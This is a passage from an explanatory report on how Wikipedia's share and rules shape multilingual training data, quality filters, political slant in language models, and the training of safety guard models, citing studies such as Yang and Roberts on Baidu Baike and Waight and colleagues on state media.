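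Wikipedia also reaches models through Common Crawl, an organisation that copies billions of web pages and publishes a new snapshot every month. A dump shows an edition on one date, but a corpus built from many snapshots can contain outdated versions of an article. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe a large multilingual corpus made from 96 snapshots taken between 2013 and April 2024. They kept one page from each group of near-duplicates, not necessarily the latest version. The Croatian edition's false account of the Jasenovac camp was online from 2017 to 2020, so a corpus of this kind could still contain it.

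### The first multilingual models

Early multilingual models learned almost entirely from Wikipedia. Google trained multilingual BERT on about 100 of the largest editions. In *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, Lample and Conneau (2019) also trained their model, XLM, on Wikipedia dumps, adding translated sentence pairs for one version. Changing an edition's articles would therefore have changed most of what these models learned about that language.

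Many Wikipedia editions were too small to train a language model. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) found that a model like BERT usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text. Even in 2021, the Welsh edition had only about 60 megabytes and the Swahili edition about 30, according to *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining* (2021). The developers of XLM-R, the successor to XLM, therefore replaced Wikipedia with CC-100, a collection of web text in 100 languages.

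Web text also produced better models. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained identical models on Wikipedia or filtered web pages, then tested whether they could recognise that one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy across four languages was 72.6% with Wikipedia and 75.9% with web pages. The gap was widest in Urdu, at seven percentage points, because Urdu Wikipedia was small.

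### Wikipedia in current models

Most current multilingual corpora consist mainly of web pages. FineWeb2, for example, contains 20 terabytes of text in more than 1,000 languages, excluding English. Developers often start with it and add other sources.

*Apertus* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of an open Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Its developers added a multilingual Wikipedia dataset of 33 billion tokens only in the last of five training stages, which they reserved for their best data. The dataset made up about 1.1% of the text available in that stage. It made up at most 0.2% of the whole training run, and probably closer to 0.1%, because the stage used only about half of its available text. The model also trained on Wikipedia pages from web crawls, which these figures don't include.

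Other developers publish less. The multilingual training data for Ling 2.0, described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), includes Wikipedia, web pages, translations and other material in about 30 languages. This data makes up 4% of the pretraining corpus, so the Wikipedia text in it makes up less than 4%.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that the developers of Mistral, Gemma (Google), Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) do not fully disclose what is in their training data, even though anyone can download the models. The report also describes the best-performing models as proprietary. Figures from open corpora may therefore be a poor guide to the chatbots that most people use.

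### How the share varies by language

The table gives a rough idea of how much Wikipedia contributes in each language by comparing the size of each edition with the amount of FineWeb2 text in that language. It uses the 2021 Wikipedia sizes from *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining* and assumes that a developer adds each edition to the FineWeb2 text once.

| Language | Wikipedia (GB) | FineWeb2 (GB) | Wikipedia's share of the total |
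|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.08 | 2,420 | 0.04% |
| Russian | 5.63 | 5,820 | 0.1% |
| German | 5.43 | 1,510 | 0.4% |
| Arabic | 1.29 | 294 | 0.4% |
| Croatian | 0.28 | 35.9 | 0.8% |
| Catalan | 1.10 | 40.4 | 2.7% |
| Basque | 0.24 | 4.30 | 5.3% |
| Armenian | 0.60 | 7.17 | 7.7% |

Wikipedia's share of the training data is about 80 times as large in Armenian as in Russian. The share depends on the size of the Wikipedia edition as well as the amount of web text in the language. Catalan and Croatian have similar amounts of web text, but the Catalan edition is four times as large as the Croatian one.

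These shares are probably too low, because the editions have grown since 2021 and FineWeb2 already contains some Wikipedia pages. Developers may also discard most of the web text. For 20 languages, Apertus's developers kept only the best 10% of web text in the last two stages. Keeping only the best 10% of the German web text in the table would raise Wikipedia's share from 0.4% to about 3.5%.

The smallest languages often have little text of any kind. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In about 70% of them, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or to Wikipedia and its sister projects. Bible websites account for most of this, and Wikipedia is only a small part of the text in most languages.

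### Repeating small languages

If a developer samples text in proportion to its size, the model learns very little of a small language. Many developers therefore sample small languages more often than their size would suggest. Lample and Conneau give the standard formula:

`q_i = p_i^a / sum_j p_j^a`

Here `p_i` is language i's share of the available text, and `q_i` is its share of the training text. The denominator adds up the numerators for all languages, so that the shares total 100%. The developer chooses the exponent `a`. A value of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and a value of 0 gives every language an equal share.

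Suppose one language has 1,000 million tokens and another has 10 million. Their shares are about 99% and 1%. Raising each share to the power of 0.3 gives 0.997 and 0.250, which add up to 1.247. The smaller language's new share is 0.250 divided by 1.247, or about 20%.

If the model trains on 1,010 million tokens in total, about 203 million must come from the small language. That language has only 10 million, so the model trains on each of them about 20 times.

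| Exponent | Small language's share | Passes over its text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.8% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 20.3 |

*mT5* (2020) calls the choice of how often to sample each language a zero-sum game. A model can memorise the few texts it has in a small language if it sees them too often, and it ends up undertrained in large languages if it sees too little of their text. *mT5* tested sampling exponents of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and chose 0.3.

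This method is still in use. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a model with an exponent of 0.5 for its non-English text, which gives Russian 4.7% of the tokens in the first stage and Yiddish 0.05%. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses 0.3 for a model of 200 languages, which leaves English with 5.7% of the training text. Salamandra's developers instead doubled the text in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and Apertus's developers kept FineWeb2's natural proportions.

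The XLM-R paper gave an exponent of 0.3, but *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that the model used 0.7. In the example above, raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 would cut the small language's share from 20% to 4%.

Wikipedia's share of a language's training text rises only if the developer repeats Wikipedia more often than the other sources. Repeating all the text equally leaves that share unchanged, but a model may then train on the same article, and any error in it, 20 times.

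### Wikipedia as a standard for other web pages

Common Crawl contains a lot of advertising, lists of keywords and garbled text. CCNet, the program by Wenzek and colleagues, sorts Common Crawl's pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia in the same language. For each of 48 languages, the researchers trained a simple language model on Wikipedia. The model predicts each word fragment from the four before it.

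CCNet then uses this model to calculate a perplexity score for each web page. The score is low if the model predicts the text well. If the model gives each fragment a typical probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity is 200. CCNet uses these scores to divide the pages in each language into three equal groups, from most to least similar to Wikipedia.

News articles and other well-written pages usually ended up in the top group. Word representations trained on the English top group scored 77.9 on an analogy test, compared with 62.0 for the bottom group. But valid text, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums, also ended up in the bottom group if its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues therefore kept all three groups and let users choose which to use.

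Meta's first LLaMA model, which Touvron and colleagues described in 2023, relied more directly on editors' decisions. The developers trained a classifier to distinguish web pages that Wikipedia cites from random ones, then discarded English web pages that it did not classify as similar to the cited ones.

With a classifier like this, a rule on sources could affect text far outside Wikipedia. Suppose a developer trains one for the national language in the harbour example, using 100,000 pages that the edition cites, 20,000 of them from the state newspaper. The classifier will probably treat the newspaper's vocabulary as a sign of quality. It will then favour other websites written in the same way, even if no Wikipedia article cites them. If the edition bans the newspaper and editors replace the links, a classifier trained on a later dump will not have these examples.

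Banning a source probably has little effect in the English edition. Even before the perennial sources list existed, fewer than 1% of English articles cited a source that editors later deprecated or blacklisted. A ban could matter more in an edition that depends on a few national newspapers.

The connection is weaker with CCNet because its score depends on common word sequences throughout a Wikipedia edition. A few articles that call protesters extremists would hardly change the score unless the edition is very small. CCNet's English model was trained on about 45 times as much Wikipedia text as its Gujarati model, so the same number of slanted articles would affect Gujarati scores much more.

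### Do current filters still use Wikipedia?

Wikipedia is no longer the usual model of quality, but some multilingual filters still use it. FineWeb2's developers used each language's edition to set limits on the form of a web page. For one group of filters, which check features such as how many lines end in punctuation, they chose limits that 10% of the reference text, normally Wikipedia, would fail. FineWeb2 also requires each page to contain at least two of the language's most common words, which the developers identified partly from Wikipedia. Some editions contained so much English that English words got onto the list, and the developers had to correct for this.

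Banning a newspaper as a source would barely affect these limits, because an article's punctuation does not depend on its sources. Rules on machine-generated text could matter more. If an edition accepts thousands of very short program-written articles, they may change what counts as normal text in that language.

FineWeb2-HQ filters FineWeb2 further, selecting pages by content. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes classifiers that identify pages similar to selected examples of structured, informative text. The examples include exam questions and conversations with chatbots, but no plain Wikipedia articles. Each of the 20 languages has its own examples, so that the biases of one language do not spread to another.

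In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) reintroduced Wikipedia by adding two sets of examples based on it, one with instructions and answers in up to 200 languages and another with questions and answers in 65. They also trained a single classifier on all languages together. Text from one Wikipedia edition can therefore influence which web pages a developer keeps in another language.

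To test the new classifier, the researchers trained small models on the pages it selected. These models averaged 42.4% in Chinese and 38.6% in Spanish, compared with 41.9% and 37.5% for models trained on pages selected by single-language classifiers. The researchers had changed the examples and combined the languages at the same time, so the gains may have nothing to do with Wikipedia. They also couldn't tell whether the classifier had learned to recognise good content or just formatting, such as Wikipedia's markup.

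Two other recent filters, both for English, use different standards. According to *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), FineWeb-Edu relies on a language model's ratings of educational value, and DCLM selects text that resembles instructions.

Wikipedia may still remotely influence filters that never use it directly. FineWeb2-HQ and Apertus's toxicity filter both use XLM-R to turn text into numbers. XLM-R was trained on CC-100, whose developers followed CCNet's method, including the perplexity score, according to *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024). After so many steps, any single Wikipedia rule probably has a negligible effect.

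Text in small languages mostly doesn't go through content filters. Apertus's developers applied quality filters to only 20 languages, because the amount of web text drops off quickly after those. To keep the languages in proportion, they kept a random third of the text in the other languages in the early stages and a random tenth in the last two. So Wikipedia often has the least influence on which other pages are chosen in the languages where its direct share of the training data is largest.

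### How good is the text?

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, cleaned every non-English edition with tools that developers normally use on messy web pages. The tools removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, because many of those articles were very short.

Most of the removed articles were near-duplicates, such as descriptions of towns that differed only in name and population. The Cebuano edition, where a program wrote most of the articles, lost 80% of its articles. The Vietnamese edition lost 58% and the Swedish edition 47%. Exact copies were rarer overall but made up almost 60% of the Yoruba edition, where many articles contained only a single word meaning "reference".

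The cleaning also removed text in the wrong script. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, for example, was mostly a copy of the English one. But filtering by script cannot detect English text in an edition that also uses the Latin alphabet, or machine translation into the right script. It would probably have missed much of the faulty text that led to the request to close the Greenlandic edition.

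Small editions were not always worse. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived, and 113 editions in languages with very few digital resources were in the top tier. The Arabic edition was in the second tier because 15% of it was near-duplicates.

To find out whether cleaning helps, the researchers trained models on the original and the cleaned text in three experiments.

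| Experiment | Result of using cleaned text |
|---|---|
| Small models, each trained on one of 50 languages | Little change for most languages in sorting texts by topic |
| XLM-R, given further training in languages it had not learned | Gains for most lower-tier editions in sorting by topic, and for all but one model in reading comprehension |
| Larger models trained on 100 editions together | Little change in reading comprehension, and slightly worse results for most languages in judging whether one sentence follows from another |

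In the first experiment, the Cebuano model improved by 12 percentage points, while the model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, got worse by the same amount. The Acehnese Wikipedia had only about 13,000 articles, and the cleaning removed more than half of them. But when the researchers trained XLM-R further on Acehnese, the cleaned text improved its score by eight points. A model already trained on other languages may need less text and benefit more from good text.

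The researchers also trained small models on randomly selected articles, using the same number as remained after cleaning. These models did worse on average, which suggests that cleaning mostly removed text of little value.

The results concern comprehension and topic, so they don't show whether cleaning makes a model more factually accurate or politically balanced. A long, original and well-written article can still repeat propaganda. Cleaning can, however, undo the effect of a rule about mass-produced articles, because once a developer removes near-duplicates, it matters much less whether an edition's editors had already deleted them.

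### How much text could one rule affect?

No study has measured how much training text depends on a single Wikipedia rule, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. Suppose the Armenian edition stops accepting a major newspaper as a source. The share of Armenian training text that changes is:

`share = f × c × rW / (rW + O)`

The last part of the formula is Wikipedia's share of the Armenian text, adjusted for repetition.

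| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| `f` | Share of articles the rule affects | 2% | Assumed |
| `c` | Share of the text in those articles that changes | 10% | Assumed |
| `W` | Size of the Armenian Wikipedia | 0.60 GB | Measured in 2021 |
| `O` | Size of the other Armenian text | 7.17 GB | FineWeb2, including any Wikipedia pages in it |
| `r` | Passes over Wikipedia for each pass over the other text | 1 or 3 | Assumed |

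The 2% is probably too high for a rule about one newspaper, because Ruwiki's editors changed only 1.75% of pages to adapt the Russian Wikipedia to Russian law. The calculation also assumes that affected articles are average in length and that the developer uses a dump made after editors applied the rule.

With one pass, Wikipedia is 7.7% of the Armenian text. Multiplying this by 2% and then by 10% gives 0.015%, or about 150 words in a million. With three passes, Wikipedia's share rises to 20%, and the rule affects about 400 words in a million. The same rule in Russian would affect about six words in a million, even with three passes.

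These are averages over all subjects, and a rule can matter much more for a subject that few people write about. Suppose the corpus contains one Wikipedia article and nine other web pages of similar length about the harbour protest. If the model is trained on the article three times and on each of the other pages once, Wikipedia supplies a quarter of its training text about the protest.

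## Do language models pick up the differences between encyclopedias?

Word representations trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, place "democracy" closer to "chaos" and further from "stability" than representations trained on the Chinese Wikipedia do. More recent experiments show that state media in a chatbot's training data can also change its answers, mostly in the language of that media. In both cases, the differences between the texts are far larger than an ordinary Wikipedia rule would produce. Models also apply what they learn in one language to others, which can weaken a difference or spread it to other languages.

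### Baidu Baike and the Chinese Wikipedia

China's government has blocked the Chinese Wikipedia on and off since its early years, and completely since May 2015. People in mainland China are more likely to use Baidu Baike, owned by the search company Baidu. In 2019 it had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as the Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu reviews every edit before publication and makes editors register under their real names. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources.

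In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings made from the two encyclopedias. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that often appear together get similar lists. Another research team had already made both sets of embeddings with the same program, so only the text differed.

Yang and Roberts chose ten categories of political words. They expected Baidu Baike to be less favourable than Wikipedia to five of them, such as democracy, and more favourable to the other five, such as the Communist Party. They then measured how close each word was to positive and negative words:

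`score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words`

They did this once with themes from Party propaganda (stability and prosperity versus chaos and decline) and once with a general Chinese dictionary of positive and negative words. The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias' average scores, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A minus sign means Baidu Baike is less favourable, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

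| Category | Propaganda themes | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33* |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91* | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70* | 0.68* |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73* |
| The Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* |
| Historical events involving the Party | 0.14 | 0.27* |
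| People the Party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* |

Fourteen of the 20 results fit the expectations. The clearest exception is people the Party denounces. Baidu Baike looks more favourable to them when the general dictionary is used. Yang and Roberts suspect the site contains too little about these people. Some well-known dissidents have no entry, and when the researchers tried to create one, the site returned an error. If they are right, leaving a subject out of an encyclopedia mostly gives a model a weak association, not a hostile one. The same could be true of people who fail a Wikipedia edition's notability test.

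Yang and Roberts then trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, to test whether the embeddings affected a practical task. Each classifier learned from the same 2,642 labelled headlines, and only the embeddings differed. The test headlines came from Google News and contained words from the ten categories.

Overall accuracy was almost the same. The best type of classifier, a small neural network, got 82.8% right with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia. But the classifiers made mistakes on different subjects. With Baidu Baike, all three types rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. There was little consistent difference for headlines about surveillance or historical events.

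One headline reported that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The simplest classifier labelled it negative with Baidu Baike and positive with Wikipedia, and human readers also considered it positive. The Wikipedia version made mistakes in the other direction, such as giving a positive label to a headline that asked whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture", which readers considered negative.

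The neural network was less sensitive to the choice of encyclopedia than the simplest classifier, with a gap less than half as large on freedom and collective action. A better model may therefore depend less on the associations it starts with, though three classifiers are too few to establish a trend.

### How far does the Chinese result apply?

The comparison is about state censorship, which affects both who writes for an encyclopedia and what they may write. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from that of other differences between the two sites. Baidu's rule on sources resembles a very strict version of a Wikipedia sourcing rule, but it is only one part of the system.

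Two Wikipedia editions usually differ less than Wikipedia and Baidu Baike do. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* found that Wikipedia editions describe "democracy" similarly, although they differ more on "censorship". The Turkish and Polish editions, for example, may therefore have no gap on democracy like the one between Wikipedia and Baidu Baike.

These word embeddings are also an old technology. They give a word the same numbers in every sentence, and each set was trained on a single encyclopedia. Current language models take the surrounding sentence into account and train mostly on other web pages, in many languages. Yang and Roberts expected newer models such as BERT to show similar effects, but did not test any.

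Nobody appears to have published a follow-up that trains the same modern model separately on two encyclopedias. Ruwiki and the Russian Wikipedia would be a better pair than the Chinese encyclopedias, because they started with the same articles. Researchers have instead looked for the origins of bias in other kinds of text.

### Western content in the Arabic Wikipedia

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 language models on Arabic sentences with a missing word. The sentences came from posts on X, and 250 of them made sense only with something from Arab culture, for example because the writer called the missing dish Arab. The study compared the probabilities that each model gave to Arab and Western words for the gap. A model that used the context correctly would almost never give the Western word the higher probability, but most models did so 40 to 60% of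 the time.

To find the source of this Western bias, Naous and colleagues compared six collections of Arabic text: Wikipedia, web pages, international news, tweets and two collections of local news. They trained a simple language model on each, which predicts a word from the three before it by counting how often they occur together. The model trained on Wikipedia favored Western words most often, followed by those trained on international news and web pages. The models trained on local news and tweets favored them least often.

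Naous and colleagues attribute Wikipedia's result mainly to the large number of Arabic articles on Western subjects. The edition's rules may have little to do with these articles. Editors may translate articles from English because they are available, and an encyclopedia is supposed to cover other parts of the world. The test may also favour tweets, since its sentences came from Twitter. Still, the result shows that neutral, accurate articles can give a model a cultural bias if they mostly concern someone else's culture.

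This bias can affect classifiers too. Naous and colleagues put Arab or Western names, foods and places into the same sentences and asked models to judge the sentiment. Nearly all the models mistook positive sentences for negative ones more often when the sentences contained the Arab words.

Later work makes it harder to blame the source text alone. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) gave models the same passages in Arabic and English and asked them to pick out a name. In Arabic, Meta's Llama 3.3 identified 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, the figures were 99.9% and 98.6%. The model could therefore recognise Arab places, but had trouble doing so in Arabic.

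One reason is that many Arabic names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", while "lasagna" has only one meaning in either language. Even the largest models barely reached 70% on common Arab place names with a second meaning, while most models reached nearly 90% on names without one.

Other languages written in Arabic script add to the confusion. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is also the Persian word for "weight". Models did worst on names that their software stores as a single unit, probably because the software then represents the name and the ordinary word identically.

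All of these problems would remain even if Wikipedia's editors changed their rules. A researcher who finds that a model treats Arab subjects worse in Arabic than in English needs to rule them out before blaming the Arabic edition. However, Naous and Xu tested whether models recognise names, and left the origin of stereotypes and negative associations to future work.

### State media in chatbots

Yang and Roberts later joined a larger team that studied how state media, rather than encyclopedias, influence modern chatbots. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its text with articles that newspapers had published on the central government's instructions and articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

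Of about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long passages with these articles, while just 0.04% were pages from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share with matching passages was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the matching documents in place.

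The team then tested whether training on such text changes a model. They continued pretraining copies of Llama 2, whose original training data included very little Chinese, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. Afterwards, they gave every version the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English.

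Each retrained version answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with one from a version without the extra Chinese text and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o should choose each version about half the time. It chose the version retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time.

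The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Some of the change therefore came from Chinese text in general, so the gap between scripted news and web pages better measures the effect of the government's wording. The original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

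The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. Answers about other countries changed much less. The experiment also worked with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

Commercial chatbots show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, without knowing which was which. On average, 75% of them considered the Chinese answer more favourable to China. For questions on other countries, the figure was 53%, close to chance. An AI judge rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China 69% of the time for answers from Claude Sonnet and 88% for those from the larger Claude Opus. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked.

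Waight and colleagues also tested chatbots on 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. In countries where the press was less free, chatbots were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. When the team repeated the audits on models from 2026, they still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English.

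These comparisons of commercial models cannot prove that state media caused the difference, because people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for other reasons and companies don't publish their training data. The Llama experiment provides some of the missing evidence because the researchers controlled the training text. It shows that text in one language can change a model's answers in that language, but not how much this effect contributes to the difference in ChatGPT or Claude.

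For models made in China, regulation is another possible cause. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, even in English. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects its training text, choice of languages and moderation policies, which makes these influences hard to separate.

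State media can also make up much more of the text than Wikipedia does, particularly in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media accounts for as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. As in the harbour example, a model could learn a government's view from these sites even without Wikipedia.

### Why a difference may not survive

Language models may pick up less of each Wikipedia edition's slant than they would if they learned each language separately, because they use much of what they learn in one language to answer in another. Most of their training text is usually in English, and Waight and colleagues cite evidence that such models partly work through English internally, even when they answer in another language.

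The Arabic results fit this. Most multilingual models in the first study by Naous and colleagues had a stronger Western bias than models trained only on Arabic. Text in other languages seems to have outweighed some of what the models learned from Arabic. The same process could help when an article in a small Wikipedia edition is slanted, because the model may also have been trained on better accounts in English. If the subject is local and English sources don't cover it, there may be nothing to correct the slant.

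Language models carry over only some factual knowledge from one language to another. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) asked four recent models the same factual questions many times in different languages and compared how often each answer came up. On a scale where 0 means every answer came up equally often in both languages, Spanish and Swedish differed by 0.13 and Bulgarian and Korean by 0.28. The differences were largest for people's occupations (0.41) and much smaller for capital cities (0.13).

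A model can give different answers in two languages even when its sources in those languages agree. If it answers 95% of questions correctly in English and 70% in Armenian, its answers must differ on at least 25% of the questions. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore separates cases where both answers are right, one is right or both are wrong. Two different wrong answers, or two defensible accounts of the same event, would be more relevant here than a gap in knowledge.

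A model can also fail to connect what it knows in one language with what it knows in another. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely give consistent answers if they don't recognise that two names in different languages refer to the same thing. Prompts that helped them match the names made their answers more consistent. Ai, Ihsani and Kan found in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) that consistency also depends on the languages' families and scripts. How much knowledge a model shares between Spanish and Swedish is therefore a poor guide to how much it shares between English and Armenian.

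Two datasets use Wikipedia to study this. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests whether models can answer questions in one language about facts that only another language's Wikipedia covers. It assumes that if an edition has no article on a subject, people who use that language online have little interest in it and have written little about it. Notability rules can make this assumption false, because editors may reject an article about a novelist who is widely discussed elsewhere on the web in that language. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) collects edits made since 2020 in the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali editions to study whether models prefer information from the language of the question.

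Developers can also reduce differences after pretraining. *PolyFact* (2026) tested several methods on two models, using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. One method made answers considerably more consistent, but the gain didn't carry over to questions that the models answered in their own words. Another worked better on such questions and in languages left out of the training. However, a dispute over whether protesters are extremists may not have a correct answer to train towards, as facts do.

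Waight and colleagues found some evidence that post-training can weaken a political slant. When they translated the instruction examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank but did not disappear. They also warn that a company could make a chatbot give the same answer in every language without removing the influence of state media, so the shared answer could still be slanted.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data. They filtered partly by topic, because Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects.

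### How large must a difference be?

The evidence doesn't establish a minimum. The closest figure is Waight and colleagues' 6,400 articles, but that number is specific to their experiment. They didn't test the model any earlier, so fewer articles might have been enough. Each training example was at most 512 tokens long, so the total was at most 3.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards.

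The scripted news probably had an unusually strong effect because the model had previously been trained on hardly any Chinese and the news came near the end of its training. Models tend to retain recent text better than earlier text. The same 6,400 articles might have had a much smaller effect if they had been scattered through the training of a model that was already good at Chinese.

The articles also repeated the same government phrases, and Waight and colleagues expect text to have the most influence when there is a lot of it and the wording is consistent. Ruwiki's editors changed about 18,000 articles, nearly three times as many, but often only by replacing a name or removing a word. The number of affected articles is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model will learn from them.

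At least 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX overlap with state-coordinated media, and commercial chatbots that probably trained on similar text give clearly different answers in Chinese and English. In the earlier estimate for Armenian, a rule against one newspaper changed about 0.015% of the training text, roughly a hundredth of the Chinese share. The effect of such a rule on answers to general political questions would probably be too small to detect.

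The comparison is closer for a single subject. In the harbour example, the Wikipedia article supplied a quarter of the model's training text about the protest, about the same as the highest share of state-coordinated text in documents on Chinese politics. But that quarter was one article, repeated three times, while the Chinese documents number in the millions. A model may not learn much from so little text. Naous and Xu found that models often failed to recognise names that appeared fewer than ten times in a large web corpus, and did best with names that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times.

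Whether a slanted article on an obscure subject affects a model may therefore depend on which matters more, the article's share of the text or how often it is repeated. The Llama experiment cannot separate the two, because each added batch of scripted articles increased both.

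## Do the differences reach safety classifiers?

Politically slanted training text can change which hate speech a classifier catches. In one American experiment, scores for detecting hate speech against Black people varied by about two percentage points depending on the text's slant, while overall accuracy barely changed. The text came from news sites and Reddit, so applying the result to Wikipedia is an inference. Developers have also trained classifiers directly on labeled comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. But current guard models learn mostly from examples that programs wrote or translated, so a Wikipedia edition's rules have little influence on them except through the base model.

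### How developers build a guard model

Developers build a guard model from a pretrained language model, called the base model, and choose the guard model's threshold by testing it on labelled texts held back from training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model with a separate threshold for each category of harm, so that developers can make it strict on the most dangerous subjects and more lenient where most questions are innocent.

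Three guard models that anyone can download show where the labelled examples come from.

| Guard model | Base model | Languages | Labelled examples | Source of the non-English examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | Qwen2.5 or Ministral | 17 | 1.91 million | Mostly machine translation, plus real chats |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | 119 | 1.19 million | Partly machine translation, into 15 languages |
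| HaloGuard | Qwen3.5 | 47 | 1.26 million | Machine translation |

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used two translation programs to translate an English collection of requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies into other languages, and gave each translation the same label as the English original. These translations make up 77% of the examples, or 1.47 million. The rest are real conversations between people and chatbots, which GPT-4o labelled.

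A language model wrote most of HaloGuard's English examples. The developers listed 2,940 kinds of request and paired each harmful kind with a harmless one on the same topic. A question about how to start a fire without being caught might be paired with one about how investigators recognise arson. Translations into 46 languages make up 62% of the collection.

Qwen3Guard's developers, a team at Alibaba, also used language models to write examples, and they set the labels by a vote among several versions of Qwen. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), 27% of the examples are in Chinese and 22% in English. Only 5.6% are in languages outside the 13 most common ones, although the guard model is meant to work in 119. For most of these languages, it has to rely on the base model's existing abilities.

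The developers credit the base model for the good results in languages with few examples, and their figures support this. They trained guard models of three sizes. On a test of toxic prompts, the smallest had an F1 score of 90 out of 100 in English and averaged 72 across 30 less prominent languages. The largest scored 92 and 84, which narrowed the gap from 18 points to about eight. If all three were trained on the same examples, as the report implies, a better base model explains the improvement.

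Wikipedia's influence on guard models like these is therefore mostly indirect. Qwen3Guard's safety policy, for example, lists extremism as a subject to flag. If the base model has learned to associate the dockworkers in the harbour example with extremism, training the guard model to flag extremism could also make it more likely to flag questions about the dockworkers. The language models that write and label the training examples may have learned the same association, but this would affect only examples about the protest.

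### What slanted text does to a classifier

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether slant in pretraining text affects the finished classifier. They continued pretraining copies of RoBERTa, an English language model from 2019, each on one of four collections: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit posts or right-leaning Reddit posts. They first removed text that a classifier had marked as hateful, so that the collections differed in political outlook without being openly abusive.

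They then trained all the copies, and the original RoBERTa, to recognise hate speech. They used the same labelled examples and settings for every model, so only the earlier text could explain a difference.

On the main hate speech test, overall accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 88.8%, with hateful and harmless texts weighted equally. Scores for hate speech against particular groups varied more.

| Additional pretraining text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
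|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

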